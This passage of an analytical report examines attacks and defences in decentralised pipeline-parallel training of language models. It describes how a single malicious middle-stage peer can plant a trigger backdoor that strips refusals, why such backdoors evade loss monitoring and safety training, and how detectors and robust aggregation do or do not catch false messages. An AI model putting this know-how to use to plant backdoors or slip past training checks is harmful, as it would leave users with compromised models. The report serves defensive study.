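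Surviving random faults is also weak evidence that a model would survive deliberate changes, because a stage's owner can choose which weights to change and in which direction. To first order, changing a stage's weights by a vector Δ changes the loss by the dot product of Δ with the stage's gradient. In a stage with N weights, a random Δ typically changes the loss 1/√N as much as a Δ of the same length that points along the gradient. The main model of Dolatabadi and colleagues has about 36 million weights per stage if they are spread evenly, so a change along the gradient would have about 6,000 times the effect of a typical random one. This estimate holds only for small changes, and it assumes that faults are spread evenly over all directions, which hardware faults aren't.

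An owner may also want to plant a backdoor rather than raise the loss. A random fault is very unlikely to create a specific hidden behaviour while leaving ordinary performance intact, so a model's recovery from such faults doesn't show that it would resist a backdoor. In other respects, judging the danger by hardware faults may overstate it. An error in a number's exponent can make an ordinary value enormous and stop a run within a few steps, but an owner who wants the finished model to be usable has good reason to avoid that.

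## Planting a backdoor from one middle stage

The attacks on boundary messages in the earlier experiments were untargeted. They were meant to ruin training as a whole, and the strongest ones did so visibly. Ersoy and colleagues point out that anyone watching the loss would notice the sign flips and noise that Lu and colleagues tested, even without knowing who sent them. A backdoor is a targeted attack that makes the model behave in a chosen way only when a trigger, such as a particular word, is in the prompt. The attacker wants the model to work well otherwise, so that people use it.

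Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data. A middle peer sees neither that data nor the model's answers. *Backdoor in the Middle*, a post by Gensyn, the decentralised-training company where the study's two lead authors work, warns that this restricted view can create a false impression of safety.

### Preparing the change outside the run

Ersoy and colleagues got around the restriction by doing all the work that needs text before the run begins. Fine-tuning starts from a base model, and if that model is public, the attacker can download every stage of it and work on their own machine, with access to the prompts, the answers and all the layers.

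The attacker trains this private copy to comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present and to refuse them otherwise. The attacker updates only the layers it will hold in the real run and freezes the rest. Subtracting the original weights of those layers from the trained weights gives a weight change for that stage. During the real run, the attacker adds this change to its weights in small portions and otherwise follows the protocol.

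A frozen stage doesn't update its weights, but gradients still pass through it, so the updates to the attacker's layers account for how later layers affect the output. In the scalar pipeline with weights 2, 3, 0.5 and 1, training stage 2 alone would move its weight from 3 to 4, and the output would reach the target of 4 without changes to the other stages. The attacker fits the change to the other stages as they were in the base model, but it can still work in the real run because fine-tuning usually moves weights only slightly.

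### How a few layers can steer the whole model

One stage can change the whole model's behavior because every later layer builds on the residual stream it passes on. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) notes that researchers can isolate and alter single components of a layer because each one contributes separately to the stream.

Refusal may depend on a fairly simple signal in the stream. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) argues that one direction controls it. To find such a direction, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the stream over prompts that a model should refuse, averages it again over harmless prompts, and takes the difference. If x is the stream at one token and r is this direction, scaled to length 1, then

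x′ = x − (x · r) r

removes it from the stream. With r = (0, 1), a stream of (4, 3) becomes (4, 0). The first number, which might represent the topic of the request, is unchanged, but the signal to refuse is gone.

A stage could act as a backdoor if it cancelled this signal only when the trigger was present. The stream that reaches the second stage carries information about every word in the prompt, including any trigger. Layers trained on the trigger can respond to it even though the peer's owner can't read the word in those numbers.

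Ersoy and colleagues did not examine how their altered layers work, so this is only a plausible mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal* argues that a single direction does not fully explain refusal. A more complicated signal would require a more complicated change, but a stage of several layers has millions of weights available for making it.

Evidence also suggests that the middle of a network matters most for refusal. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) finds that a segment of middle layers is the most important for recognising malicious requests. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) compares similar models with and without safety training and also places refusal in mid-network blocks. If this holds generally, reserving the first and last stages for trusted peers leaves outsiders with the layers where tampering could do the most to disable refusals. Ersoy and colleagues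 tested only the second of four stages, so their results don't show which position is the most dangerous.

### What the experiment found

Ersoy and colleagues divided Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta with 16 layers, into four stages of four layers. They made the second stage malicious and fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance. They then gave it harmful requests, such as one for instructions on making malware, and used another model, Llama Guard 3 8B, to classify the answers as safe or unsafe.

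Adding the trigger to the prompts cut the share of safe answers from 80% to 6%. Gensyn reports that without the trigger, the attacked model behaved much like one from a clean run. The clean model gave unsafe answers to 20% of the requests, so the attack accounts for about 74 percentage points of the 94% unsafe answers seen with the trigger.

Ersoy and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning itself may have caused the clean model's unsafe answers, which is plausible even though the training conversations were about finance. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared more than 200 fine-tuned models with their base models and found that training on tasks that are not necessarily harmful can change safety-related behaviour. The size and direction of the change varied considerably between models.

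Ersoy and colleagues then gave the finished model safety training, but the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of the harmful requests. The safety training was well matched to the problem, because it used harmless answers from the same collection of requests that the attacker had drawn on. But it was gentle, with a learning rate a tenth of the one used for fine-tuning and 500 steps instead of 750. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most in each step, so safety training could move the weights only about a fifteenth as far as fine-tuning could. A longer or stronger round might have removed more of the backdoor, though possibly while weakening the model's other abilities.

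The same safety training did erase a backdoor that the peer had added all at once at the start of fine-tuning. Adding it all at once also caused a large spike in validation loss, whereas adding it gradually barely changed the loss. The gradual backdoor may have lasted because the other stages had time to adapt to each small addition, or because less fine-tuning remained after the last addition to weaken it. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

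Ersoy and colleagues describe the attack in their abstract as independent of the domain or dataset that the model learns, but their experiment used only finance conversations. They also expect the attack to work when reinforcement learning replaces supervised fine-tuning, but they did not test this. They report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the percentages would vary between runs.

No independent replication or published reply appears to exist as of early October 2026. Ersoy and colleagues posted a summary on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where the only response by June was an automated list of similar papers.

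### Why a normal loss is no proof of integrity

Validation loss is an average over a fixed set of text. If none of that text contains the trigger, the model's response to the trigger doesn't affect the average. Even if one example in 10,000 contained the trigger and the backdoor raised that example's loss by 5, the average would rise by only 0.0005. Dolatabadi and colleagues found much larger differences between runs with different random seeds.

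In the clean run, the loss on finance conversations looked normal, yet one in five harmful requests produced an unsafe answer. You can't detect a change in refusals from the loss on finance text, whether or not there is an attacker.

Testing the finished model's behaviour helps with ordinary safety problems but may not find a backdoor, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. A project could try every token in Llama 3's vocabulary, but there are about 16 billion possible pairs, and a trigger can be longer than two tokens.

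Another form of joint training also has this weakness. In *Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang et al., 2026), a single participant planted triggers in safety-trained language models without reducing their performance on ordinary tasks.

The same reasoning limits Dolatabadi and colleagues' convergence theorem for their detector. A backdoored model can also converge to a point where the gradient is zero, because a loss that never covers the trigger produces no gradient to remove the hidden behaviour. Their experiments measure harm by validation loss, by which this backdoor would count as almost harmless. They list backdoors as a separate threat and focus on disruption of training.

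Nobody appears to have tested whether the checks on boundary messages would detect this attack. If the fine-tuning data don't contain the trigger, no message during the run will reflect an activated backdoor, so the checks could detect only side effects of the changed weights on ordinary text.

### Systems in which the attack might fail

The attack requires a public base model. Ersoy and colleagues argue that decentralised fine-tuning practically has to use one, because handing out stages of a proprietary model reveals its weights, and encrypting them still takes far too much computation for training. When a model is trained from scratch, the weights start out random and change a great deal, so the attacker has no trained copy to practise on unless the project publishes checkpoints along the way.

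Two of the same researchers had earlier tried a similar attack without such a copy. Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023), in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, studied a set-up in which clients hold the lower layers of an image classifier and a server holds the rest. The malicious server had the labels, but it could influence the clients' layers only through the gradients it sent back. In one method, the server mixed in poisoned examples from a simulated client. In the other, it altered the clients' activations as they arrived. The highest success rate was 100%, on images of handwritten digits, but the attacks achieved little in most other cases, particularly when the clients held more of the layers.

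Later work suggests that keeping weights private makes a backdoor harder to plant but doesn't rule it out. In *Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), the malicious server holds only the middle layers and sees neither inputs nor labels, so its position is close to that of a middle stage peer. It records the activations it receives and uses them with a separate dataset, about a tenth the size of the clients', to approximate the missing first layers. After training ends, it alters its own layers to plant the backdoor. Pu and colleagues report considerable success on three models and three datasets. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025), a survey of attacks on split learning, describes other backdoors planted by the server. Ersoy and colleagues' claim to have the first backdoor attack on pipeline parallelism therefore holds only if split learning doesn't count as pipeline parallelism.

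The attacker also has to know which layers its stage will contain. In Agora, the system behind Pluralis-8B, a peer can't choose its stage. Avraham and colleagues describe an admission service that sends each newcomer to a stage short of capacity, mainly to keep the pipeline balanced. The attacker therefore can't know its layers in advance, but Ersoy and colleagues note that it could prepare a separate change for every possible stage. In a long training run, it could also wait for its assignment and then prepare just one. The admission service can shut out a peer by not renewing its credential, which prevents further tampering but doesn't remove a backdoor already in the model.

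Finally, the experiment had one peer per stage. If a stage had replicas, a malicious peer's rewritten weights would reach the final model only through averaging or copying. Whether a backdoor would survive averaging with the other replicas' weights is untested.

The size of the stage may also matter. The malicious peer held a quarter of the model's layers. In the main experiment by Dolatabadi and colleagues, each peer held one layer of 16, and larger models may have dozens of stages. An attacker with a smaller share of the layers has fewer parameters to alter, but no published experiment shows how small a share would be enough to plant a backdoor.

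### Defences built for other settings

Ersoy and colleagues leave defences to future work. Most existing defences assume that each participant trains or exchanges something whose behaviour others can test. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a method for peers that exchange adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a shared model. Each peer compares the behaviour of its neighbours' adapters with that of its own, and the peers then vote on which to reject. This cut the attack's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. A middle-stage peer can't run such a test alone, because it needs the rest of the model to turn a prompt into an answer.

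Another approach relies on honest training to gradually remove a backdoor. In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) study trainers who take turns updating a whole model. The owner picks each trainer at random and checks about 10% of the steps. An attacker needs a long series of turns to plant the backdoor, while honest turns weaken it. In a pipeline with one peer per stage, the malicious peer makes every update to its own stage, and honest peers update only the other stages. A project could get closer to the paper's conditions by regularly moving peers between stages, provided that each new peer continued training the stage honestly.

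A defence applied to the finished model does not require seeing inside the pipeline. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the recipient of a suspect model plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to stop responding to that trigger. This is meant to remove the unknown backdoor too, on the theory that both depend on shared internal mechanisms. The defender needs neither the attacker's trigger nor a record of the training run, so a project could try this on a model trained in a pipeline. There is no published test of it against a backdoor planted from a single stage.

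## Why robust aggregation has nothing to compare between stages

Data-parallel training has a well-studied defence against dishonest workers called robust aggregation. The system combines the workers' weight gradients by a rule that limits how far a few outliers can pull the result, instead of taking a plain average. This requires several estimates of the same quantity, most of them from honest workers, which boundary messages don't normally supply.

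### Three rules on five gradients

Suppose five replicas of a stage each submit a gradient for the same two weights. Four are honest and submit (−5, −3), (−6, −4), (−8, −3) and (−7, −3). These gradients differ because the replicas processed different examples. The fifth replica is malicious and submits (42, 21).

**The median** takes the middle value at each position separately. The first values in order are −8, −7, −6, −5 and 42, so the middle one is −6. The median of the second values is −3.

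**Krum** selects one submitted gradient whole. Dolatabadi and colleagues credit it to Blanchard and colleagues (2017) and describe it as the first rule of its kind. Krum scores each gradient by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of workers and f is the most that may be malicious, and selects the gradient with the lowest score. In this example, it counts two neighbours. The gradient (−7, −3) has squared distances of 1 and 2 to its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 3. The other honest gradients score 4, 6 and 6, and the false one scores 5,714.

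**CenteredClip**, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts from a reference point, usually the previous step's result, and limits each worker's gradient to a maximum distance from it. Suppose the reference is (−5, −3) and the limit is 3. The honest gradients are all within the limit, so the rule leaves them unchanged. The false one is about 53 away, so the rule reduces that distance to 3 before averaging.

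| How the system combines the gradients | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the four honest gradients | (−6.5, −3.25) |
| Plain average of all five | (3.2, 1.6) |
| Median | (−6, −3) |
| Krum | (−7, −3) |
| CenteredClip | (−5.67, −2.93) |

The plain average of all five has the wrong sign for both weights, while the three robust rules stay close to the honest average. Making the false gradient a thousand times larger would not change the median or the gradient Krum selects, and it would barely change CenteredClip's result.

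These rules work because all five workers estimate the same thing, the gradient of the average loss at the weights they share. Honest estimates cluster around that value, so an estimate far from the rest is suspicious, and one in the middle is usable. The rules also require most workers to be honest. The median needs more than half, and Krum's guarantee for n workers and f attackers requires n > 2f + 2, so withstanding one attacker takes at least five workers. In eight earlier studies listed by Dolatabadi and colleagues, the malicious share ranges from 19% to 47%.

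### One producer for each message

If each stage has only one peer, each boundary message has only one producer, so taking a median returns that producer's values unchanged. Lu and colleagues call this a lack of comparable values and argue that a stage can't apply outlier detection directly because it receives values only from its neighbour.

They add that a defence would have to run much more often than in data parallelism, where workers exchange gradients once per iteration. In a pipeline of 16 stages, each micro-batch crosses 15 boundaries forward and 15 backward, and any of those 30 messages could be false.

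Adding replicas would provide values to compare, but Lu and colleagues argue that it is hard to get enough of them without wasting computing power. This objection is weaker for large internet runs, which already use replicas to process more data. The Pluralis-8B stage described earlier had 16 machines, so up to 16 activations can leave the same stage at about the same time, and a defence could compare them.

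### Replicas with different examples

Those 16 activations belong to different micro-batches, so they differ even when every peer is honest. Each replica of the next stage needs the activation for its own examples.

Take three copies of the scalar pipeline, whose stages multiply by 2, 3, 0.5 and 1. Their inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and the target is four times the input. The honest stage 2 peers output 6, 12 and 18. If the system replaces all three messages with their median, 12, as a precaution, stage 3 outputs 6 in every pipeline.

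| Input | Target | Honest message from stage 2 | Honest error at the output | Error if stage 3 receives the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 12 | 18 | −3 | −6 |

The average loss rises from 2.33 to 7.33 although nobody cheated. In the first pipeline, the error even changes sign.

Honest weight gradients also differ between replicas; in this example, they are −6, −24 and −54 at stage 3. But training uses their average, because the aim is to lower the average loss. The average of three activations isn't useful, because it doesn't correspond to any example in the batch. Averaging activation gradients isn't useful either, because each is the derivative with respect to one particular activation.

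Lu and colleagues argue instead that activations vary more with the training data than gradients do, so rules based on averages can't ensure accuracy. That reason is weaker, because averaging less varied activations would do less damage but still wouldn't produce the right input.

Robust aggregation has nothing to compare between stages because replicas of the same stage work on different examples. If three peers had computed the same activation, the next stage could take the median of the three. Dolatabadi and colleagues also mention the different data, but they argue that aggregation is impossible for two further reasons: activations from different workers come from different layers, and each stage depends on the one before. The first doesn't apply to replicas of the same stage, and the second doesn't prevent the next stage from taking a median.

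### Comparing statistics instead

Instead of replacing messages with an aggregate, a system can use messages from other replicas and earlier steps to learn what is normal, then flag any message that doesn't fit and pass on the rest. Dolatabadi and colleagues built their detector, SENTINEL, on this idea.

The verifier at each boundary keeps a moving average m of the messages there:

m ← β · m + (1 − β) · (average of the replicas' current messages)

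In the main experiments, β was 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients. The verifier measures the distance between each new message and m in four ways. The first three are the average absolute difference, the squared difference after rescaling the message and m to the same average and spread, and the share of positions where their signs disagree. The fourth, the sliced Wasserstein distance, projects the values onto random directions and compares how they are distributed along each.

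Honest messages also differ from the average, so the verifier estimates the usual distance from the messages it accepted over the past 100 steps. It flags a message if its distance differs from the median distance by more than the interquartile range times a multiplier. For example, if the middle half of the distances runs from 0.9 to 1.1 around a median of 1.0, the interquartile range is 0.2. With a multiplier of 1.5, the verifier accepts distances between 0.7 and 1.3. It then adjusts the multiplier to keep false alarms near a chosen rate.

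The range also has a lower limit, so a message can be suspicious because it is too close to the average. This may help explain why the detector caught all the attackers described earlier who sent a drifting average of past messages, even though they knew how the method worked. Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute this result to the honest majority, because an attacker's average covers only part of what the verifier sees. But a copied average also lacks the normal variation of real messages, which the lower limit could detect.

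#### What it caught

The most demanding of the main tests mixed the attacks. Three of the eight workers in each of 13 stages were malicious, for a total of 39 attackers. They all started at the same time, each with a randomly assigned attack on either activations or gradients. Precision is the share of banned workers who were malicious, recall is the share of malicious workers who were banned, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

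| Text | Attackers banned, of 39 | Honest workers banned | Precision | Recall | F1 | Loss with detector | Loss without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 36 | 7 | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8% | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| FineWeb | 36 | 8 | 81.8% | 92.3% | 86.7% | 3.827 | 3.840 |
| OpenWebText | 34 | 3 | 91.9% | 87.2% | 89.5% | 3.784 | 3.778 |

More impressively, training finished with a loss within about 0.01 of a clean run's, even with almost 40% of the workers in the attacked stages malicious.

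F1 alone is a poor guide to how well a detector protects the model. It counts every attacker equally, but missing a few workers that send destructive messages can harm the model more than missing many that send mild ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues repeated the C4 test with one distance measure at a time. The sliced Wasserstein distance had a lower F1 than the rescaled squared difference (56.2% against 75%), but its final loss was also lower (6.332 against 10.274).

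The detector also did less well in larger tests. With a 4-billion-parameter model and 176 workers, recall fell to 68.6% and F1 to 79.6%, and the loss was 0.046 above the clean run. Dolatabadi and colleagues report consistently high F1 scores, above 90% in their introduction and above 85% in their conclusion, but several of their results are below both figures.

#### What it missed

The detector failed most clearly on sign-flipped gradients, which it missed entirely on C4 and FineWeb. On OpenWebText, it banned mostly honest workers in response to them. When attackers flipped 1% of the signs, it banned 4 of the 24 attackers and 29 honest workers (16.7% recall and 12.1% precision). The final loss was 3.990, slightly worse than the 3.957 without any checks.

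The detector partly failed against matched noise in gradients. On C4, it caught 75% to 79% of the attackers using this method, but took 100 to 230 steps on average. For most activation attacks it took about six steps, near the minimum of around five, because a worker is normally banned after five violations. The runs with matched noise ended at losses of 3.94 to 3.97, compared with 3.82 without an attack.

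The detector misses these false messages because it tests whether a message is typical, and a false message can be typical. Robust aggregation similarly can't reject a false gradient that lies among the honest ones, but the harm is limited because the result also lies among honest estimates of the right answer. A typical activation, however, can still be entirely wrong for the text being processed.

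#### Why it needs a history

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested the detector without its memory by setting β to 0, so that the reference was the average of a single step's messages. This setup is close to ordinary outlier detection among replicas. When attackers sent stale activations, recall was 100%, but precision fell to 23.08% and the loss ended at 6.248.

Banning all 104 workers in the 13 attacked stages would give the same precision. If 24 of them were attackers, as the percentages in the main experiments suggest, it would be 24/104, or 23.08%. The high loss may therefore be due as much to the bans as to the stale activations.

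With β at 0.9, precision in this comparison was 100% and the loss was 3.826. (The main results for the same attack are 88.9% precision and a loss of 3.841.) Sampling noise is probably part of the reason. An average over eight replicas contains only eight messages, all for different text. If the weights did not change and honest messages were independent, a moving average with β at 0.9 would be about as steady as an average of 152 messages. Even a β of 0.6, equivalent to 32 messages on the same assumptions, gave 94.7% precision.

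A recent history also lets the detector catch stale activations, even though they would be normal inputs to the next stage. The weights change over 100 steps, and typical activations change with them. An old message may stand out because it comes from an older version of the model, even though the verifier can't detect that it belongs to different text.

#### What it takes for granted

The verifiers have to be honest, and all messages have to pass through them. In SWARM, the trainers already relay the messages and can act as verifiers on ordinary processors. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that a worker for a 4-billion-parameter model would cost about $1.21 an hour on Amazon's cloud, compared with $0.15 for a trainer, so they think a project can afford to run every trainer itself.

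Training also has to start with only honest workers, so the verifiers learn the right averages. This warm-up lasted 1,000 steps in the main experiments. When checks began earlier, the detector still caught attackers but also flagged many honest workers, because activations change quickly early in training.

Finally, fewer than half of the workers at each stage may be malicious. If a verifier flags more than half of a stage's workers at once, it treats the flags as the result of a natural change in the data or the model and drops them.

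An honest majority across the whole system doesn't guarantee one at every stage. A stage with eight replicas loses its honest majority when at least four are malicious. If a quarter of all peers are malicious and the system places peers at random, any given stage has about an 11% chance of losing its honest majority, and the chance that at least one of 13 stages does is about 79%. If only 5% of peers are malicious, the chance across 13 stages drops to about 0.5%. The experiments avoided this by putting the same number of malicious workers in every attacked stage.

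Dolatabadi and colleagues offer a formula for how many malicious workers random placement can absorb. With b malicious workers, p stages and d replicas per stage, every stage keeps its honest majority with a probability of at least 1 − ε if

b ≤ dp/2 − p · √( (d/2) · ln(p/ε) )

For 13 stages, eight replicas per stage and a probability of 95%, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula gives no guarantee. It allows for malicious workers only with at least 12 replicas per stage. The formula is conservative, as the 0.5% figure shows, but it doesn't cover a grid of the size used in the experiments.

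SWARM's changing routes create another difficulty. Each trainer keeps its own moving average and updates it with one message at a time. If a trainer misses a malicious worker, it adds the false messages to its average. Other trainers that later route micro-batches through the same worker may also miss it and corrupt their own averages. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that the trainers could then flag every honest worker at that stage, whereas in a fixed grid at most one pipeline's workers would be flagged. For this reason, they stress calibrating the thresholds carefully. The trainers also share their violation counts, so an attacker's count doesn't restart with each trainer.

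### Honest replicas, tainted gradients

Weight gradients do meet the main condition for robust aggregation, because the replicas of a stage estimate the same quantity. The all-reduce already brings these estimates together, so a project could replace the plain average with the median or Krum. That would limit the effect of a peer that submits a false weight gradient. But false boundary messages also lead honest peers to submit wrong gradients, so most of the submissions may be wrong, and these rules tolerate only a minority of bad ones.

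In a grid of 8 pipelines and 16 stages, suppose that 8 of the 128 peers (6.25%) are malicious. Each is at a different middle stage in a different pipeline, and all send false activations. Every stage has at least seven honest replicas out of eight, so any of the three rules should be able to handle each stage. But every pipeline contains a malicious peer, so all eight honest replicas of stage 1 receive wrong activation gradients and submit wrong weight gradients, and the median of those is also wrong.

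What matters for the all-reduce is therefore the number of tainted pipelines. In the earlier scalar attack, stage 3's weight gradient was −6 in an honest pipeline and 42 in a tainted one. With eight pipelines, the two ways of combining them give:

| Tainted pipelines | Plain average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 1 | 0 | −6 |
| 3 | 12 | −6 |
| 4 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 24 | 42 |
| 8 | 42 | 42 |

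In this example, the median removes all the damage as long as fewer than half of the pipelines are tainted. This works even though honest peers submitted the bad gradients, because the median depends only on the gradients' values. Once more than half are tainted, the median is worse than the plain average because it discards the untainted gradients.

One could object that eight attackers would be lucky to land in eight different pipelines. Random routes make such luck unnecessary. If a fraction q of the peers at each of m middle stages is malicious, routing is even and all of them are active, the share of routes that pass through at least one is

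1 − (1 − q)^m

With 5% malicious peers at each of 14 middle stages, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

| Malicious share at each middle stage | Tainted routes, 5 middle stages | Tainted routes, 14 middle stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 13% |
| 2% | 10% | 25% |
| 5% | 23% | 51% |
| 10% | 41% | 77% |
| 25% | 76% | 98% |

Longer pipelines are more exposed. With 14 middle stages, malicious peers can taint half of the routes if they make up 4.8% of peers, compared with about 13% for five middle stages, as in Pluralis-8B. Attackers taint fewer routes if they falsify only some messages or only gradients, since gradient errors reach only earlier stages.

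Robust aggregation can work poorly even when most routes are clean. In SWARM, a replica adds up the gradients from several micro-batches before the all-reduce. Suppose each first-stage replica combines 16 micro-batches. With five middle stages and 5% malicious peers, 77% of the micro-batches are clean, but all 16 are clean in only about 2% of the replicas. The other replicas submit gradients that include corrupted micro-batches. These may still be close to the honest gradient if the false messages have little effect, but Krum has almost no fully clean gradients to select from.

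The count also doesn't measure how much harm each tainted route does. A little added noise barely changes the weight gradients, and the update may still be good even if most of the gradients are slightly wrong. The arithmetic shows when the usual guarantee stops applying, but it would take an experiment to find out what happens then.

Dolatabadi and colleagues come closest to such an experiment, but they kept their own detector running throughout. They trained on FineWeb under mixed attacks, replacing plain averaging with Krum in one test and in the other with Bulyan, a related rule that selects several gradients and then trims extreme values. The final loss was 3.873 with Krum and 3.883 with Bulyan, compared with 3.827 in their earlier mixed-attack test, which used the detector with plain averaging. They conclude that the two kinds of defence complement each other and that the robust rules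 do not significantly affect convergence.

This shows that Krum and the detector can run together, but not how Krum would perform alone, because the detector had already removed most of the attackers. The slightly higher losses might come from Krum using only one of eight gradients, but the attackers' timing also seems to have differed between the tests, so the losses aren't strictly comparable. Neither Dolatabadi and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues report a run in which a robust aggregation rule was the only check against false boundary messages.

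Krum alone would probably have performed poorly in the main detection experiment. Six simultaneous attackers tainted an average of 4.4 of the eight pipelines, while Krum's guarantee with eight workers covers at most two bad gradients. Krum might do considerably better against a single attacker, which taints one of the eight pipelines in a fixed grid.

### Repeating the same work

Robust aggregation becomes possible between stages if several peers process the same micro-batch with the same weights. Honest peers will produce the same output, apart from small rounding differences between graphics cards, so an output that differs by more than that is false. Two copies can reveal a disagreement, and with three, the next stage can take the majority value.

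With 5% malicious peers, a randomly chosen group of three has about a 0.7% chance of having a malicious majority. Over 14 middle stages, about 10% of routes would include such a group, compared with 51% when each stage relies on one peer. A malicious pair must also return the same false value to outvote the honest peer. Otherwise, all three outputs differ, which shows that something is wrong. But using three peers to do the work of one cuts training speed to a third.

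The scheme that Lu and colleagues propose, in which each stage keeps a copy of the previous stage's layers to check its output, needs one repetition. They argue that this detects every false message, since it checks the computation itself and doesn't depend on what messages usually look like. Their experiments don't measure detection separately, because they consider the logical argument sufficient. (It assumes exact arithmetic. With different graphics cards the check would need a tolerance, though a far smaller one than a detector needs for natural differences between texts.)

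The usual estimate is that duplicating work halves throughput. Dolatabadi and colleagues list 6,483 tokens per second for duplicated work and 12,966 for their own method. The first number is exactly half the second, and they call the comparison conceptual, so it looks calculated rather than measured. They also describe a simplified version in which 160 of 320 workers only repeat the work of the other 160. Lu and colleagues acknowledge extra training time but give no throughput figure.

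Half the original speed is a reasonable estimate if the checker repeats everything. But a checker can verify boundary messages in both directions without computing the weight gradients, which take about a third of the work. Repeating the rest adds two thirds to the arithmetic and leaves about 60% of the original speed. The checker also has to keep its copied layers up to date. If it computes their weight gradients itself, it is back to repeating everything. If it downloads the updated weights from the suspect peer, it avoids that work but will accept rewritten weights as correct.

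Memory may be a bigger problem for volunteers. Lu and colleagues note in the earlier version of their study that the redundant layers take up extra memory on the graphics card. A model is split into stages because it doesn't fit on one card. Under this scheme each card has to hold two stages' layers, so the stages must be smaller, which creates more stages and more boundaries between them. Without a central server, each stage also has to send three activations instead of one: its input and output to the next stage, and its output again to the stage after that.

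Rechecking only a random sample takes less computation. If a trusted machine recomputes 5% of a peer's micro-batches, it catches a peer that falsifies all of them after 20 on average, and within 59 with 95% probability. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random checks because some attacks do serious damage within a few iterations. That is a good reason not to rely on random checks alone, particularly when the paper's detector usually needs about six steps. The argument is weaker for mild attacks. The detector took 100 steps or more to catch matched noise in gradients and never caught reversed gradients on C4, while recomputing one falsified message would reveal either attack. A project could use the statistical test to stop large deviations quickly and a small number of exact checks to find false messages that look normal.
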